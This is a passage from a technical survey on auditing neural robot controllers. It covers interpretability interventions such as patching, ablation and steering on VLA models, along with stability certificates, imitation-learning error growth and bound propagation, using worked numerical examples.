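The loss function itself favours dropping weak signals. Suppose a signal of strength $s$ lies along a direction that no other feature shares. Its contribution to the loss is $(s-\alpha)^2 + \lambda\alpha$, which is smallest at

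$$\alpha = \max\!\left(0,\; s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Any signal weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears from the dictionary. For the action expert in the stove task, Ahmed and colleagues used $\lambda = 16$ on vectors scaled to an average length of 32. In this simplified case, a signal must be stronger than 8, a quarter of the average length, to appear. The network may be able to use much weaker signals.

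A probe can sometimes recover what a dictionary misses. In a second real-robot task, stacking cups, linear probes on the backbone predicted the next action with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but the backbone's dictionary had a named feature for only one next action, closing the robot's hand. So the network may represent a person's hand even if an auditor finds no feature for it. If the auditor does find one, the arm may also respond to people's hands through signals that the dictionary left out.

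## Testing whether internal signals cause the robot's actions

To find out whether the arm avoids a hand because of a particular signal, an auditor can change that signal while the network runs and see whether the motion changes.

### Ways to change a signal

Ablation removes the signal, activation patching replaces it with the one recorded in a different run, and steering changes activations during operation to get a particular behaviour. In each case the rest of the network recomputes its output from the changed activations, and the auditor compares the result with what the unchanged network does.

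An auditor who ablates a signal has to choose what to replace it with. Zero may never have occurred there in training, so if the robot fails, that may only show that the unfamiliar value disrupted the network. For example, Grant and colleagues set one layer at a time to zero in X-VLA, a VLA model with 1 billion parameters. The model failed every LIBERO task whichever layer they chose, so the results reveal little about what any particular layer does. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing an image token with the average token from the training data. In practice, they blur random parts of the image and measure how much the action changes.

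Patching mostly avoids this problem because the replacement comes from a real run of the same network. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) gives an example with an apple on the robot's left and a banana on its right. The instruction asks for the apple. The researchers also run the network with an instruction to pick up the banana, and copy activations from that run into the apple run. They use the same noise in both runs, so only the patch can change the motion. They then calculate

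$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{patch}-\tau_o,\; \tau_{ref}-\tau_o\rangle}{\lVert \tau_{ref}-\tau_o\rVert^2}$$

where $\tau_o$ is the planned path without the patch, $\tau_{patch}$ the path with it, and $\tau_{ref}$ the path the network plans when someone asks for the banana. If the patch has no effect, $E$ is 0. If it sends the arm all the way to the banana, $E$ is 1.

To find out what the copied activations represent, the researchers swap the fruit in the other run while still asking for the banana, so the target there is on the left. If the activations represent "banana", the patched arm should go right, where the banana is in the original scene. If they represent "left", it should keep going left. Patching the noun's activations in early layers sent the arm to the banana. But when the researchers patched the connections through which the action expert reads the backbone, $E$ never exceeded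 0.022 in this comparison, and it was much larger when the target's location differed between the two runs. The action expert therefore seems to receive a location, not the name of an object. In MolmoBot, one of three models tested, patching one of the 36 connections moved the path more than halfway to the other object.

An auditor should not rely on $E$ alone, because it measures only movement in the direction of the reference path. A patch that pushed the arm sideways into a person's hand could score zero.

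### One action or a whole run

These patches changed only the plan at the start of each episode, and the robot did not carry out the changed plan. Many researchers test this way because they can repeat the test with exactly the same images. When a robot executes the changed action, it sees different images from then on, which also affects its later actions.

Suppose a patch shifts the gripper by 1 centimetre in every half-second cycle, and the controller corrects a fraction $c$ of the deviation that has already built up. The deviation $d_n$ after $n$ cycles, in centimetres, follows

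$$d_{n+1} = (1-c)\,d_n + 1$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the deviation levels off at 2 centimetres. If the controller corrects nothing, the deviation reaches 20 centimetres after ten seconds. If the existing deviation grows by 10% per cycle, because the arm moves into less and less familiar positions, it reaches 57 centimetres in the same time. A test of one action would give the same result in all three cases.

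*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* includes a closed-loop check. The researchers trained a version of MolmoBot whose action expert reads only three of the 36 backbone layers. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. A similarly restricted π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials on a real robot, compared with 64 for the original. The removed connections were therefore not needed to complete these tasks. But the restricted π0.5 took 24% less time over its successful trials, and the researchers rule out faster computation as the reason. The restriction had changed how the arm moved in a way that the success rates did not show but that a person reaching across the table might notice.

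### Steering speed, height and grasp

The first attempt to steer VLA models through their internal signals was *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Häon, Stocking and colleagues. It uses the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Each vector $w_i$ makes the network more likely to output certain tokens. The researchers picked 10 or 20 vectors whose most likely tokens related to "fast" or "slow", and set their weights $f_i$ to a constant, whatever the input.

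OpenVLA was steered in simulation on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts of each task per setting. The arm moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" steering vectors than with the "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from slightly negative to large, so in at least one setting the "fast" vectors apparently did not speed the arm up.

They also steered the model π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm, with ten rollouts per variant. The "low" vectors made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, but the "high" vectors made little difference. To test speed, Häon and colleagues computed the steered actions at every step but executed only the unsteered action. This showed that the "slow" vectors shorten the next movement, but not whether a steered arm would finish the task slowly or get stuck. The researchers warn that their method can confuse "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

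Buurmeijer and colleagues borrow two ideas from control theory. A system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs, and controllable if its inputs can move that state to any desired value. For a linear system with known equations, a short calculation can check both properties. For VLA models, they call a feature observable at a layer if a single function reads it correctly from the activations for every input. They call it controllable if a single function can change the activations so that the robot's behaviour falls within a target range, again for every input. They acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly in practice, and measure how often their functions succeed.

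They read the feature with a linear probe that has weights $W$. If its prediction $\hat\xi$ is above the upper limit $\xi_{max}$, they add the smallest vector that brings it down to the limit:

$$u = (\xi_{max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the arm should lift a cup by at most 10 centimetres and the probe predicts 14. Adding $u$ changes the prediction by $W^\top u = -4$, to 10. This works for every image, but it guarantees only the probe's prediction. The actual lift depends on the rest of the network, the motors and all the later cycles.

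The researchers steered π0.5 in closed loop and compared their method with rewording the instruction and with the feed-forward method of Häon and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with the preferred outcome.

| Preferred outcome | Rollouts per method | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Feed-forward steering | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps wine bottle at the base (simulated) | 100 | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
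| Grasps coffee mug by the handle | 50 | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Picks banana, not metal fork, for the blender | 50 | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Picks glass bowl, not plastic, for the oven | 50 | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Probe-based steering clearly changed what the robot did, and it added only about 1% to the computing time. But in 13 of the 50 mug trials, the robot still grasped the rim and put a finger in the coffee. Even 50 correct choices in 50 trials would be consistent with the robot picking the fork up to 5.8% of the time (95% upper confidence bound). Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters on the robot's commands. Clipping the commands also worked well for limiting how high the arm lifted an object. Steering is therefore most useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on motion, such as which bowl to put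 in the oven.

### Replayed motions

Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded the activations in two layers of π0.5's action expert while a robot did one task, then gave the robot a different scene and instruction and overwrote the activations in those layers with the recorded ones at every step. In 1,968 simulated episodes, the resulting actions were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. For two other models, the figure was 52.1% (SmolVLA, 720 episodes) and 57.0% (GR00T N1.5, 270 episodes), where 50% would mean the actions were closer to each task's equally often.

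They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The arm performed the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when they swapped the recorded and requested tasks. It never did this without the recorded activations. They then moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed its gripper on air or picked up the wrong block. The researchers conclude that the network stores a motion tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why VLA models fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres.

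The experiment is weaker evidence for that than it may seem. The two layers are the last two of 18, close to the output, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the action expert's activations can be largely a copy of the action. Overwriting these layers at every step is therefore similar to playing back the recorded commands, which would send the arm to the old position. Without the overwriting, the same controller moved the arm to the object's actual position. The result shows that these layers determine the motion, but not how the network normally decides where to reach.

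Better evidence of memorisation comes from smaller controllers. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that diffusion controllers trained on a small number of demonstrations essentially work as a lookup table. The controller finds the training image most similar to the current one and repeats the actions that went with it:

$$A(o) = A_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert \phi(o) - \phi(o_i)\rVert$$

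Here $\phi$ turns an image into a vector, $o_i$ is a training image and $A_i$ the action sequence recorded with it. When the researchers showed a diffusion controller pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced an action sequence from its training data. As a lightweight alternative, they built a controller that performs the lookup explicitly and raises an alarm when the closest training image is too different from the current one.

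If a controller works this way, part of the audit becomes easier. The auditor can go through the recorded sequences and check, for example, that none exceeds a speed limit. But a sequence that was safe in its own scene may not be safe in the current one. If the demonstrators cleared cups with nobody at the table, none of the sequences shows how to avoid a hand. The auditor would still have to explain which images the controller treats as similar. A hand covers only a small part of the picture, so the closest match could easily be an image with the same cup positions but no hand. An alarm loose enough to stay off for new cups might stay off for the hand as well. The arm could also jerk when it switches from one recorded sequence to another.

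It is unclear how far this applies to large VLA models. On the UR10e, π0.5 reached for the moved object when nobody interfered with its activations. A lookup table could do this only if some demonstration had the object in roughly that position.

### Information the network has but may not use

Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction a model had received by probing its late layers, with over 99% accuracy in every language-based model they tested. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The instruction often made little difference where the scene already suggested what to do.

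In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the layers where the instruction affects the robot's actions. They took 10,000 recorded LIBERO steps and changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or by naming an object that was not in the scene. They then copied activations from the original instruction into individual layers of the action expert in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and measured how the prediction error changed. Reversed directions and an empty instruction had a strong effect on both models, while missing objects had a much weaker one. The robot did not move in these tests, and they always measured the error against the original demonstration, so the results show that the words influence the action, but not that the robot would follow the new instruction.

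Memory of earlier images matters more for the person at the table, whose hand may disappear behind a jug. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, tested whether VLA models use the previous image, with 250 pairs of consecutive images and no rollouts. In Octo-Small, a model with 27 million parameters, a probe could predict the previous scene from the activations with an $R^2$ of up to 0.40. But at most 0.02 remained after they subtracted what the current image explained, so the model had stored almost nothing about the previous scene beyond what the current image showed.

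They then replaced the activations for the previous image with those from another episode. The model draws fresh noise each time, so even replacing activations with identical ones shifted the action by about 0.15 on their scale. They subtracted this amount from the measured shifts. At layer 4, the remaining shift was 0.087 when the current image was clear and 0.141 when it was completely black. Blurring the image or covering part of it did not significantly increase the shift, and from layer 6 onward, neither did making it black.

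Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses the past only as a fallback. Their numbers support a weaker claim, because the same replacement at the first layer shifted the action by 0.356 even when the current image was clear, though some of that shift may be confusion caused by a mismatched image. Unlike Octo, the third model they tested, CronusVLA, depended less on the past when the current image was black. An auditor therefore can't assume that π0.7 will remember a hand behind a jug just because it receives six earlier frames.

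### When removing a signal changes nothing

If removing a signal has no effect, it is tempting to conclude that the network does not use it. A small example shows why this can be wrong. Suppose a controller sets the arm's speed, as a fraction of full speed, from two signals that each detect obstacles:

$$\text{speed} = 1 - \min(1,\; p_1 + p_2)$$

Near an obstacle both signals equal 1, so the speed is $1 - \min(1, 2) = 0$ and the arm stops. If the auditor removes either $p_1$ or $p_2$, the speed is $1 - \min(1, 1) = 0$ and the arm still stops. An auditor who removes one signal at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. But if both are missing, the speed is $1 - 0 = 1$, and the arm drives into the obstacle at full speed. Both signals could also be lost during operation, for example if a glove suppresses one and dim light the other.

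Patching in the other direction would reveal the role of both signals. With no obstacle, both are 0 and the arm moves at full speed. Copying in either $p_1 = 1$ or $p_2 = 1$ from a run with an obstacle stops the arm. But this test would also fail if the rule were speed = 1 − $p_1 p_2$, because copying in either signal alone would do nothing, even though removing either one near an obstacle would send the arm forward. The auditor therefore needs to try both removing and inserting signals.

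Real controllers may well contain this kind of redundancy. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single dictionary feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. They read this as a sign that networks spread each concept over several features, though some of the features may not matter. Networks can also have backups that become active only when the main signal is missing, so recordings of normal runs would not show them at work. Wulff and Cangelosi mention such self-repair as a possible explanation for some of their results.

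The auditor could remove signals in pairs, but a dictionary of 16,384 features contains 134 million pairs. Testing them all at one per second would take more than four years, and there are about 730 billion groups of three.

A common shortcut is attribution patching, which uses the network's gradient to estimate the effect of many patches at once:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{clean} - a_{corrupt})^\top\, \nabla_a M$$

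Here $a_{clean}$ and $a_{corrupt}$ are the activations in the two runs, and $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the measured quantity $M$ changes with small changes to the corrupted run's activations. The shortcut fails in the obstacle example. When both signals equal 1, a slight change in either leaves the speed at zero, so the gradient is zero and the shortcut would predict no effect even from removing both signals.

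Wulff and Cangelosi compared the shortcut with real patching. The correlation between the two was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. When they reversed the directions in the instruction, the shortcut predicted effects near zero in several of π0.5's layers where real patching produced large ones. They suggest the cause may be a threshold or saturation effect, like the one in the obstacle example.

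### Average effects and worst-case bounds

All of these experiments measure effects on a sample of episodes. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as the gripper's speed, and $m'$ is its value after the intervention, the average effect over $n$ episodes is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m'(o_i,\epsilon_i) - m(o_i,\epsilon_i)\big)$$

where $o_i$ is an observation and $\epsilon_i$ the noise. The score that Zhang and colleagues use for parts of an image is an average of this kind. A worst-case bound is a number $B$ such that

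$$|m'(o,\epsilon) - m(o,\epsilon)| \le B \quad \text{for every } o \in O \text{ and } \epsilon \in N$$

where $O$ and $N$ are stated sets of observations and noise.

The two can be completely different. In the obstacle example, suppose every sampled episode shows either a bare hand in good light, so that both signals equal 1, or no hand at all, so that both are 0. Removing $p_1$ never changes the speed, and the average effect is exactly zero. But if each signal can take any value between 0 and 1, the effect of removing $p_1$ is

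$$\min(1,\; p_1+p_2) - \min(1,\; p_2)$$

which is 1 when $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$. The worst case is therefore a change from standing still to full speed. More episodes of the same kind would not reveal it, however many the auditor ran.

With two signals and a known formula, an auditor can find the worst case by hand. For a VLA model, the auditor would need to know which combinations of activations can occur. If no image produces $p_1 = 1$ together with $p_2 = 0$, a bound that includes this combination is too pessimistic. To exclude that combination, the auditor would have to describe every image the cameras might record and trace what the network does with each.

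The auditor would also need a limit on how much the remaining layers can amplify a change. Suppose each of 18 layers can enlarge a difference by at most a factor of 1.5. The limit for all 18 is then 1.5¹⁸, or nearly 1,500, even if real differences hardly grow. A flow-matching controller also runs its action expert several times per chunk, which loosens the limit further. Bound propagation can give tighter limits for small networks. Buurmeijer and colleagues leave bounds on the effects of their interventions to future work.

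Such a bound would still apply to only one action chunk. If an intervention can shift the gripper by at most 1 centimetre per cycle, the total deviation stays below 2 centimetres only if the closed loop removes at least half of any existing deviation in every cycle. The auditor would have to prove this for every scene in which the arm might operate, which requires a model of the arm and the cups as well as the network.

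## Carrying stability proofs over to learned controllers

Researchers have proved stability for closed loops that contain a neural network when the machine's equations are known. These networks have a few dozen neurons and take a handful of numbers as input instead of camera images. But the proofs hold for every state in a region throughout the run, which no experiment on a VLA model's activations can establish.

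### Training a controller together with its proof

Finding a Lyapunov function for a finished controller is hard. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore train the controller and the function $V$ together, so that each can adapt to the other. They require

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

for every state $x_t$ in a region $S$ around the target, where $\kappa$ is a small positive number fixed beforehand. To define $S$, they choose a box of states and keep the part where $V$ is below a threshold $\rho$. They also require the next state to lie in the box. A machine that starts in $S$ can then never leave it, because $V$ keeps falling, and it must approach the target.

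Suppose the robot joint, without its delay, gets a new velocity command every 0.1 seconds. The network commands four times the error $e$, up to a limit of 0.5 radians per second. With $V = e^2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ must fall by at least 10% at each step. From an error of 1 radian, one step reduces the error only to 0.95, so $V$ falls by 9.75%, which is too little. The condition holds for errors up to about 0.97 radians, which is where the certified region ends. The joint would also settle from 1 radian, but this proof does not show it.

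Training alternates between looking for violations and removing them. A gradient search finds states in the box that violate the condition, and the software adds them to a list. It then adjusts the controller and $V$ to reduce the violations at the listed states and to extend $S$ to more states that the engineer wants to include. The search can miss violations, so finding no new ones does not prove that the condition holds. After training, a separate program called a verifier checks the condition for every state in the box. It repeats the check with different values of $\rho$ to find the largest one that passes.

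Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease throughout the box, even at states outside $S$. When Yang and colleagues tried this on a simplified quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that moves only in a vertical plane, the search always found more violations. They could certify the drone only after dropping the requirement outside $S$. The table shows the systems for which they trained and certified controllers.

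| System | Dimensions | Neurons per controller layer | Box around the target | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | ±12 rad | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | ±3 in both states | 39 s |
| Quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | 8, 8 | ±0.75 m, ±90° tilt | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | ±72° | 94 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8, 8 | ±0.1 m in height, ±36° tilt | 8.9 h |

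In the last two rows, a second network estimates the state from the pendulum's angle or from six lidar distances. The proof must then cover the estimation errors as well as the state, which doubles the number of dimensions. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) builds on this work with the same two kinds of measurement. It splits the box into smaller pieces during training, as the verifier does.

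Splitting takes much more computation as dimensions are added. Cutting every dimension in half once would divide the lidar quadrotor's box into 256 pieces. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, one angle and one velocity per joint. Each cup adds 12 for its position, its orientation and how fast both are changing. With three cups, there are 50 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ pieces, not counting any people at the table. Yang and colleagues describe the dimensions they reached as moderate and say they would like to try images.

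Their proofs also assume that the equations are exact and that only the starting state is uncertain. The guarantee does not cover a slightly weaker motor or a late measurement, so the certificate does not give the auditor a stability margin.

A proof produced by software can be wrong because of an error in the code. Yang and colleagues found such an error in an earlier method, which its developers had used to certify a six-dimensional model of an aircraft. The code should have skipped only a tiny box around the target, where every coordinate is below 0.1 in magnitude, but it skipped every state where at least one coordinate was that small. With coordinates between −1 and 1, that is 47% of the region. After the developers corrected the code, the method could not complete training on the aircraft model.

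### Certifying a disk margin during training

A disk margin does allow for errors in the model. Junnarkar and colleagues guarantee one by alternating between two steps. A reinforcement learning step changes the network's parameters to earn more reward, with no regard for stability. If the software cannot certify the margin for the new parameters $\theta'$, a second step replaces them with the closest ones that it can certify:

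$$\min_{\theta}\;\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert \quad \text{such that } \theta \text{ has a certified disk margin}$$

To certify a network, they separate it into a linear system and its activation functions, the simple curves that make it nonlinear. For a common curve such as tanh, the output $w$ always lies between zero and the input $v$, so

$$w\,(v-w) \ge 0$$

The proof uses only this inequality and a similar one that limits how far the real plant may differ from the model. The goal is to find a Lyapunov function $V = x^\top X x$, where $x$ contains the states of the plant and the controller and $X$ is a matrix. The requirement that $V$ never increases then becomes a requirement that a larger matrix have no positive eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming solves such problems efficiently if the unknowns enter the matrix linearly, but initially the controller's parameters multiply the entries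 of $X$. A change of variables removes most of these products, and the software holds one remaining quantity fixed during the projection.

The proof has to work for every curve that satisfies the inequality, not just for tanh, so it can fail even when the network is stable. But it also covers a family of uncertain plants, including ones whose deviation from the model is nonlinear or changes over time.

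Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod one metre long. The controller had 16 activation functions and two internal states. They required a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees stability if the gain alone changes by up to 3 dB or the phase alone by up to 20 degrees. Averaged over three training runs, the certified network earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a maximum of 4,000. A linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500, and networks with no guarantee earned about 3,000. The certified network therefore earned about a quarter less than the networks with no guarantee, while the linear controller earned about half as much as they did.

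The required margin is below NASA's target for the nominal model of a launch vehicle. More importantly, the certificate applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod and two states, while the simulation used a flexible rod and four states. Engineers use margins to absorb such differences, but the paper does not show that this margin is large enough. On the helicopter, one missing dynamic mode brought the yaw margin below its requirement.

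The method can't be applied to the arm at the kitchen table in the first place. It needs equations for the plant and measurements that are a known function of the plant's state. For the rod, the measurement is the position of its tip. For the arm, it is an image of cups and a hand, which is not a known function of the state.

### A margin at one input

Without such equations, an auditor could still approximate the network near one particular input. Its output then responds to a small change $\delta x$ in the input as

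$$\delta y \approx J\,\delta x, \qquad J = D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2\, D_1 W_1$$

where $W_\ell$ contains the weights of layer $\ell$ and $D_\ell$ the slopes of its activation functions. The weights are always the same, but the slopes depend on the input, so $J$ does too.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses this approximation to rank neurons by how strongly the input moves them and how strongly they move the output, two measures borrowed from control theory. In a network with one input and four hidden neurons, at an input of 0.5, a small change in the input moves one neuron by 74% of that change and another by only 7%. At inputs where the activation functions were saturated, or nearly flat, the input had less influence and a different group of neurons became the most important, so even in a network this small, an explanation that is correct at one input can be wrong at another.

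Moon's analysis leaves out the plant, so it gives no stability margin. An engineer could calculate one by combining $J$ with a linear model of the plant, but it would hold only near the input where $J$ was computed. Suppose a network controls the joint with the 0.1-second delay. Each radian of error adds 4 radians per second to the command up to an error of 0.05 radians, and 20 radians per second beyond that. The gain at the target is still 4 per second, with the same comfortable margins as before, but at an error of 0.06 radians the local gain is 20, above the stability limit of 15.7.

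If the joint starts at rest 0.04 radians from its target, it settles. If it starts 0.5 radians away, it overshoots by 0.65 radians, and its swings keep growing until the motor reaches its top speed. The calculation at the target would not show this.

In *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, Islam and Bhadani (2026) linearise a neural network along a whole trajectory instead of at one point. The network predicts how the state of a simple electrical circuit changes over time. They found that inputs could influence every state and outputs revealed every state along all the trajectories they tested. But they describe these measures as local, and explain that a broader analysis is limited when a system has several equilibria, because its behaviour then depends on where it starts.

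A flow-matching controller can be worse than either example, because a slight change in the image can switch its path from one side of a hand to the other. A linear approximation around one image does not show how small a change would cause that switch.

### When small imitation errors grow

VLA models learn their motions mostly from demonstrations, and they can make small errors in copying the demonstrator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially over a long run, even when the plant is stable both on its own and with the expert in control. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks at least exponentially, up to a constant factor.

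Their proof relies on two plants that the learner cannot tell apart. With one choice of their numbers, the first state variable changes as follows, where $u$ is the command:

$$\text{plant 1:}\quad x_1' = 1.5\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2 + u, \qquad \text{plant 2:}\quad x_1' = -0.875\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2 + u$$

In the demonstrations near the target, $x_1$ is always zero. They show that the expert cancels the effect of $x_2$ by commanding $-0.75\,x_2$, but not how the expert would respond to $x_1$. The learner therefore commands $u = a\,x_1 - 0.75\,x_2$, where the demonstrations don't determine the number $a$. With this command, each step multiplies $x_1$ by $1.5 + a$ on the first plant and by $-0.875 + a$ on the second.

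For $x_1$ to shrink, $a$ must be below −0.5 on plant 1 and above −0.125 on plant 2. No value meets both conditions, and even the best compromise lets $x_1$ grow by 19% per step on both plants. A tiny error elsewhere in the copied behaviour is enough to make $x_1$ nonzero and start the growth. With no command, both plants would settle, because $x_2$ keeps $x_1$ from growing on plant 1, but the learner removes this effect by copying the expert faithfully.

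Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which a controller trained on demonstrations makes larger errors during execution than on the demonstrations. The ratio between the two errors grows in proportion to $1.05^H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. After 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 commands a second, $1.05^H$ is about 131. The result holds for any training method that uses only demonstrations, provided the controller responds smoothly to the current state and any randomness in it has the same distribution in every state. If the plant itself may be unstable, the growth can be as fast as $2^H$, and no kind of controller avoids it.

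In their simulations of such a task, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in execution rose. Random commands did better than every learned controller because the plant settles on its own. These are worst cases, and the theorem does not show that clearing cups is one of them, but an auditor still cannot treat a low training error as evidence of stability.

Action chunks can keep errors from growing over a run. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) proves that if the plant is stable on its own and the robot executes long enough chunks without feedback, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The network must also plan each chunk as if it were controlling a system that it would stabilise, but that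 system need not resemble the real plant.

A simplified version of the argument shows why length matters. Suppose each step shrinks a disturbance to a fraction $\rho$ of its size, both in the plant and in the system the network plans for, and a change in the state alters the planned command by at most $L$ times as much. If two runs differ by $d$ when a chunk of $\ell$ commands begins, then at its end they differ by at most

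$$\left(\rho^{\ell} + L\,\ell\,\rho^{\ell-1}\right) d$$

The first term is what remains of the original difference, and the second is the effect of the different commands. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the factor is 1.9 for a single command, so differences may grow. The factor drops below 1 at 35 commands and is 0.29 at 50. If the plant settles faster, with $\rho = 0.8$, 15 commands are enough. π0.7 executes 15 or 25 commands from each chunk, so whether a bound like this applies depends on how quickly its joints settle, which an engineer can measure.

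Zhang and colleagues point out that the stability they assume can come from low-level PD controllers, because small disturbances die out in a joint that tracks position commands. That is reasonable for the arm moving through empty space, but it fails once the plant includes the cups. If the gripper nudges a cup one centimetre to the side, the cup stays there, and if the cup tips over, the difference becomes much larger. Two runs that begin almost identically may not converge again, regardless of the PD controllers.

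Longer chunks also delay the robot's response to a person. Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success on a difficult simulated task of hanging up a tool, but no person reached into the scene in that task. At the kitchen table, a robot executing a chunk of 35 commands would go 0.7 seconds without a new observation of the person's hand.

For plants that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the motion during the expert's demonstrations but record the commands the expert intended, so the data include recoveries from small deviations. They mix these runs with undisturbed ones, because noisy runs alone would bias what the controller learns. Simchowitz and colleagues likewise prove that errors grow at most in proportion to the number of steps if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path. However,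 the noise method assumes smooth dynamics, and the dynamics are not smooth when a gripper makes contact with a cup.

### Controllers that people can read

Another approach is to use a controller that people can read instead of a large network, such as a short formula, a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf, or a program written by a language model. An engineer can go through such a controller line by line, but the closed loop can still behave incorrectly.

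A tree with only two leaves turns a joint up at 0.5 radians per second when it is below its target, and down at the same speed otherwise. Without delay, the joint always moves toward its target, and the squared error can be used to prove that it gets there. With the 0.1-second delay, the joint overshoots by 0.05 radians before turning back, and it keeps swinging past the target in both directions, completing a cycle every 0.4 seconds. At the end of a 60-centimetre arm, the gripper swings 3 centimetres to either side. Nobody could find this fault by reading the tree, because it comes from the delay. If the leaves contained linear formulas, an engineer could calculate a margin for each one, but those margins would not cover the switching between leaves.

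In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) found similar faults in trained controllers. They looked for persistent bad orbits, which are runs that repeat forever without reaching the target. A search program first finds a run that almost repeats. The software then uses interval arithmetic, which accounts for every possible rounding error, to prove that an exactly repeating run exists nearby.

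One of their subjects was a published formula for swinging up a pendulum and balancing it. Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $a$ the torque:

$$a = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27$$

In the simulator used for training, a formula for controlling a pendulum scored −150 on average, almost the same as a deep network's −149, where zero is perfect. Cyranka and colleagues then changed only the rule the simulator uses to calculate each next state. The network scored −138, but the formula's score fell to −703. They proved that under the new rule the pendulum can swing forever instead of balancing. A real pendulum would differ from the training simulator by more than this change.

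Another formula, fitted to a network's behaviour and then refined, has such an orbit even in the training simulator. At those settings, their search also found a run in which a fitted formula scored −9,870 over 1,000 steps, the same as a pendulum that hangs straight down and never moves. The worst run they found for the deep network scored −426. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, one formula kept the pole almost upright while the cart accelerated away.

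The deep networks had faults too. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the cart's network has mild repeating orbits in its training simulator. When they halved the time step, their search found a much worse run. They suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but two small benchmark problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

Readable controllers are still easier to audit. An auditor can see that the pendulum formula divides by $\cos\theta$, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, and can ask what happens there. A short formula is also easier to prove things about. For the cart, Cyranka and colleagues could prove how badly the formula's worst runs score, but couldn't do the same for the deep network, because the intervals became too wide as they passed through its layers at every step.

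## Proving limits on what the network can output

Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's outputs that hold for every input in a given set. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, the method that failed on the deep cart controller. A two-neuron example, small enough to work through by hand, shows why the intervals become too wide.

### Bound propagation by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the gripper's speed near a person's hand. It receives the distance to the hand in metres, $x_1$, and a number between −1 and 1 that describes the context, $x_2$. The speed, in decimetres per second, is

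$$\text{speed} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.1\,x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.1\,x_2)$$

The auditor wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.3 when the hand is 0.4 to 0.6 metres away, whatever the context.

Since $0.1\,x_2$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the number inside each ReLU lies between 0.3 and 0.7. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the speed is at most 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. This bound is above the limit, so the proof fails.

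The network's output may still stay within the limit. The sum $x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$ reaches 0.7 only if $x_2$ is 1, and the difference $x_1 - 0.1\,x_2$ reaches 0.7 only if $x_2$ is −1. $x_2$ cannot be both at once, but interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps only the lowest and highest values for each neuron.

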